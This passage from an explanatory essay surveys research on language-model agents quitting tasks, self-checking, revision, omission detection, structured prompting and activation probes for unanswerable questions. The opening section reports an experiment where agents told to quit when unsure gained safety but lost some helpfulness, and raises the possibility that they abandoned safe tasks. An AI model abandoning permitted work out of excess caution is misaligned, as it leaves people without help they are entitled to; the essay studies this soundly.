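An agent with nobody to ask can sometimes abandon the task. Plaut reports a 2025 experiment in which 12 language models worked as agents on 144 simulated tasks involving tools. Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions. The first was the standard prompt, and the second added that the agent could quit at any time. The third, the most detailed, told the agent to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. Another language model scored each attempt for safety and helpfulness on scales from 0 to 3.

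| Change from the standard prompt | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Told that it may quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Told when it must quit | +0.40 | −0.03 |

The commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models gained 0.64 points in safety on average, more than the openly available Llama and Qwen models, but some of them also lost more helpfulness.

The experiment doesn't show that the option to quit caused the improvement, because the detailed instructions also told the agents to think about safety. Plaut plans to test a prompt that gives the safety instruction without mentioning quitting. The averages also don't show how often agents abandoned safe tasks.

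The agents can't have followed the detailed instructions literally, because nobody can rule out every negative consequence of sending an email or moving a file. An agent that tried would get stuck like Dennett's third robot. The small loss of helpfulness suggests that the agents mostly applied the instructions to risks that seemed serious, which is presumably what was intended.

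## Whether checking its own work helps an AI system

An agent with nobody to ask can still do a self-check, which means reviewing its own answer or assumptions without outside feedback. For example, a language model might reread a program it has written. Error messages from running the program count as outside feedback, as do facts the model looks up and reviews by a second system. Such feedback can supply information that the model lacked the first time. In a self-check, the model has only the same question and training, plus its earlier answer.

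### Why an omission is harder to catch than a slip

If a language model writes that 7 × 8 = 54, anyone who redoes the multiplication will find the mistake. But leaving out a relevant factor doesn't make any of the written steps wrong. The gardener left out the sun, but her arithmetic is correct, so a reviewer who checks every step will find no mistake. A reviewer who starts from her description of the problem, as a self-check does, also has no more reason than she had to think of the sun.

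Language models that review other people's text show the same difference. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a model that reviewed clinical notes had an AUROC of 0.811 for wrong statements but 0.575 for omissions, where guessing would give 0.5. The comparison isn't exact, because the wrong statements came from a separate collection labelled by physicians. On that collection, telling the model to check for completeness as well raised the share of faulty texts it flagged from 87.8 to 96.8 per cent, and the share of sound texts it flagged from 52.8 to 72.9 per cent. It flagged more texts without getting better at telling faulty texts from sound ones.

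In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), language models corrected lists of acceptable answers to vocabulary questions. Qwen2.5-7B caught 70.6 per cent of the wrong answers that the researchers had added, but restored only 10.0 per cent of the right ones they had deleted. It also removed an average of about two answers from lists that were already correct, so part of its success in catching wrong answers came from deleting freely. A model ten times larger narrowed the gap only by adding many unsupported answers. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), human readers as well as language models had more trouble detecting missing steps than contradictions or invented facts.

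### When both passes miss the same thing

Suppose a system's first pass misses a relevant factor 30 per cent of the time, and its check also misses 30 per cent. If the two misses are independent, both happen in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent, of cases. But they may have the same cause. If the wording of a question draws attention to the distance and away from the car, it can do so both times. In the worst case, the check misses everything that the first pass missed, and 30 per cent of the omissions still get through. If r is the correlation between the two misses, the share that gets through is

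0.09 + 0.21r

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 19.5 per cent, more than twice the figure for independent checks.

Different language models don't necessarily make independent errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If each of the 15 had been right 80 per cent of the time and their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right more than 99 per cent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more strongly correlated errors, so a check by a second model may become less independent as models improve.

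### Revising an answer

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that self-checks often made models less accurate. GPT-4 solved 95.5 per cent of a sample of 200 school maths problems. Its score fell to 91.5 per cent after it reviewed its answers, and to 89.0 per cent after a second review.

Earlier researchers had reported improvements, but some had used the answer key to stop the model from revising answers that were already right. With that help, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5 per cent. Other improvements came from review prompts that explained the task better than the original prompt had. On one writing task, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When Huang and colleagues wrote a clearer original prompt, the model scored 81.8 without revision and 75.1 with it.

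Those models are now old, and newer results are mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied 29 openly available language models. Revising their own answers made 20 of 28 models less accurate on yes-or-no questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on school maths, and 9 of 26 on problems about inferring causes from correlations. The procedure varied between models, so these counts are only a rough guide.

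The effect of revision depends on how many answers are right to begin with. If A is the initial accuracy, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and H the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

(1 − A)R − AH

Two of the models that Zhang tested repaired the same share of their wrong answers:

| | Right at first (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) | Change in accuracy (points) |
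|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | +25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes-or-no questions | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | −1.1 |

The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it had so many right answers that revision still introduced more errors than it fixed. A system that already gets more answers right needs a more reliable check for revision to help.

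Self-checks work best when the model can compare its answer with an explicit list of conditions. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five language models logic puzzles that required setting each variable to true or false so that every clause in a formula held. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only requires going through the clauses. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97 to 100. Each model changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1 per cent of the puzzles. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, Haiku corrected a wrong answer on 12.75 per cent of the questions but changed a right answer to a wrong one on 13.25 per cent.

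The formula in these puzzles states every condition, so a model that checks each clause can't miss one. The car-wash question is almost the opposite, because the answer "walk" contradicts nothing in its text.

Reasoning models review their answers without being told to. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight of these models did on maths problems after first reaching an answer. More than 90 per cent of the models' checks left the answer unchanged, and usually under 2 per cent turned a wrong answer into a right one. Many checks followed an answer that was already right, so the overall effect on accuracy is more informative. The checks took up 17 to 48 per cent of the models' output and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

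Kang and colleagues also trained two ordinary language models on worked solutions with different amounts of checking. Solutions with more checking made the models more accurate, almost entirely because their first answers improved. A model can therefore benefit from examples of self-checking without getting much better at finding its own mistakes.

### The same mistake in someone else's words

A model that leaves an error alone may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may be able to correct it but not try. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, distinguished between these explanations by putting the same error in two places. The model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3. But when the researcher inserted the same sentence into the model's own reply and let it continue, the model stopped without correcting it.

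Tsui's measure of this difference is

blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error / success after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of right answers falls when an error is in its own reply rather than the user's. For example, a fall from 60 per cent to 15 per cent is a blind spot of 75 per cent. The average for 14 language models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so these models could often correct the error once prompted to reconsider.

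Training seems to explain much of the problem. Most of the ordinary training examples that Tsui examined contained no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while examples produced by reasoning models contained many. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76 per cent. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies than with errors elsewhere.

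However, Tsui had planted these errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made themselves and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. Presenting an answer as someone else's would therefore leave most mistakes of this kind uncorrected. The planted errors were also wrong statements, so the 64.5 per cent figure doesn't measure how often a model overlooks something it left out.

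### Naming the gap before judging it

A reviewer can more easily check a model's judgment that a text is "insufficient" if the model identifies what is missing, such as the date of a merger, because the reviewer can then look for the date in the text. Jain and Garimella based their identify-then-verify method on this.

The method first prompts a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to identify what information is missing from a text. It runs the prompt five times, with some randomness, because the model's replies often contradict each other from one run to the next. A program converts each reply to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the reply most similar to the others. GPT-4o then searches the text for the supposedly missing information. The method labels the text sufficient if GPT-4o finds the information and insufficient if it doesn't.

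In one example, a text describes how the hotel company Hilton bought a majority interest in the group behind the NoMad brand, and the question is whether NoMad will expand abroad as quickly as two other Hilton brands did. A language model prompted only to answer or abstain gave a confident "yes". Identify-then-verify found several missing pieces of information, including how quickly the other two brands had expanded, which is necessary for the comparison.

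The improvement over a direct yes-or-no judgement by GPT-4o was largest on questions that required inference:

| Accuracy (%) | Direct judgement | Identify-then-verify |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (linking two facts) | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| MuSiQue-Full (linking two to four facts) | 59.5 | 72.1 |
| Questions on BBC texts | 63.9 | 78.8 |
| SQuAD v2 (finding a stated fact) | 82.9 | 69.5 |

On SQuAD v2, the method did worse until the researchers adopted their stricter standard for sufficiency, which raised its accuracy to 84.1 per cent. But they made that change after seeing which tests had gone badly.

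The verification step removed up to 37 per cent of the errors that remained after the guesses alone. This isn't a pure self-check, because Llama made the guesses and GPT-4o, a stronger model, checked them. Llama might have been less successful at checking its own claims.

Verification only rejects guesses about gaps that aren't there, so the method can't find an omission that none of the five guesses mentioned. If only one guess names the important factor, choosing the most typical reply will probably discard it. Verification also doesn't show whether a missing factor is relevant. A search would confirm that the question about six loaves doesn't mention a discount, but someone still has to judge whether that matters.

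### Writing down the goal first

A system can also examine its assumptions before it answers, as Judge-Then-Solve training requires. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, tried a simpler version with the car-wash question. The prompt used STAR (situation, task, action, result), a format for preparing interview answers, so the model had to write out the situation and the task before recommending an action.

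Jo ran each prompt 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Prompt | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user, including where the car was parked | 6 |
| The role and STAR | 17 |
| The role, STAR and the facts | 19 |

The facts about the user helped less than STAR, although they included the car's location in the driveway. Jo attributes the difference to the task line. In all 17 correct replies with STAR, that line was about getting the car to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it was about getting the person there. Jo's explanation is plausible, because a language model bases each new word on what it has already written. But the model may also have written a better task line in the runs where it was already likely to answer correctly.

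After each wrong answer, Jo also asked the model how the car would get washed if its owner walked. Without STAR, the model then corrected itself at least 95 per cent of the time, so it had the knowledge it needed. But that question almost gives away the answer, and Jo notes that "Are you sure?" would have tested self-correction better.

In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo put the same STAR instructions into the prompt of a working interview-coach product, which had more than 60 lines of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 0 of 20 right with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. With the original short prompt, it got 100 of 100 right.

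Jo's explanation is that the longer prompt told the model to lead with specifics, which made it give its conclusion before its reasoning. In a separate trial, the reply began "Short answer: Walk", then worked through STAR, recognised that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo's explanation can't be the whole explanation, because in the 20 runs with no correct answers, no reply mentioned that the car had to be there, even after the conclusion.

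Both studies are very small. With 17 successes in 20 runs, the true success rate could be from about 62 to 97 per cent. Both studies used the same question and one family of language models. The second study never tried Sonnet 4.6 without STAR, so the newer model might have done well without it. Neither study included a version of the question in which walking was right, so STAR may only have made "drive" more likely. On CORE-100, which does include such versions, similar prompts rarely improved selectivity.

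### Signs of a gap inside the model

A language model's internal activity might show that a question is incomplete even when the model's answer doesn't. Researchers look for this by training a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally as it processes many questions labelled complete or incomplete. They then test whether the probe can classify new questions.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five reasoning models on maths problems, some of which were unanswerable. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, but they abstained on only 17 to 54 per cent of the unanswerable problems. For most of the models, probes of their internal activations classified problems as answerable or unanswerable with more than 80 per cent accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

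The researchers also interrupted the models and asked them to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models often explained correctly, but the researchers had already told them that it was unanswerable. The probe results don't have this weakness, because they come from the models' ordinary reasoning.

Liu and colleagues then used the probe to monitor the models and encourage them to abstain when it detected a gap. With this monitoring, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Llama 8B abstained on 60.9 per cent of the unanswerable problems, up from 16.9 per cent. Its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only about one percentage point.

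That paper's title overstates the evidence. A successful probe shows that the model's internal activity contains information about whether the question is complete. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, let alone that it knowingly gives a wrong answer. The probe learned from labelled examples and might be detecting something correlated with incompleteness, such as odd wording or difficulty.

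An experiment that changes the internal activity is stronger evidence. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) describes a pattern of activity that distinguishes unanswerable questions, and reports that strengthening it made the model abstain. The pattern therefore affects behaviour, but it could represent a tendency to decline questions, which would produce the same result even if the model didn't recognise that a fact was missing.

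*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested how widely such signals apply, using six openly available language models. Probes trained on one set of maths problems worked on another, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97. A classifier given only the words did far worse on the maths problems, so wording alone doesn't explain the probes' success there. But in conversations where the user revealed the details one message at a time, probes trained on single questions usually indicated a message or two too early that the model had enough information.

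In another test, four of the models were made to abstain whenever a probe detected a gap. Qwen3.5-9B's rate of correct behaviour, which counts both justified abstentions and right answers, rose from 37.8 to 58.9 per cent. A one-line prompt telling the model to abstain when necessary raised it to 63.6 per cent instead, and the prompt also beat the probe for the other three models.

In conversations, the probe's output determined when a model asked the user for more information. This improved the final answers of two models, worsened those of a third and had no clear effect on those of the fourth. Replacing the probe with the correct labels would have raised success by at most eight percentage points. Much of the remaining difficulty was that the models made poor use of the user's replies. Similarly, agents in simulated laboratories often ignored the results of their own experiments.

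Even a reliable probe would show only that something is missing, and the model or a person would still have to work out what. Most of this research uses questions with a missing fact, so it is unclear whether the same signal appears when a question depends on an unstated condition. Researchers could find out by training a probe on incomplete maths problems and testing it on pairs such as the couch and the lamp, where the two questions have different right answers but both seem complete.

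A language model computes the same thing from identical text whether or not a variable is missing, so no probe could detect that the gardener's two unlabelled columns of numbers leave out sunlight.
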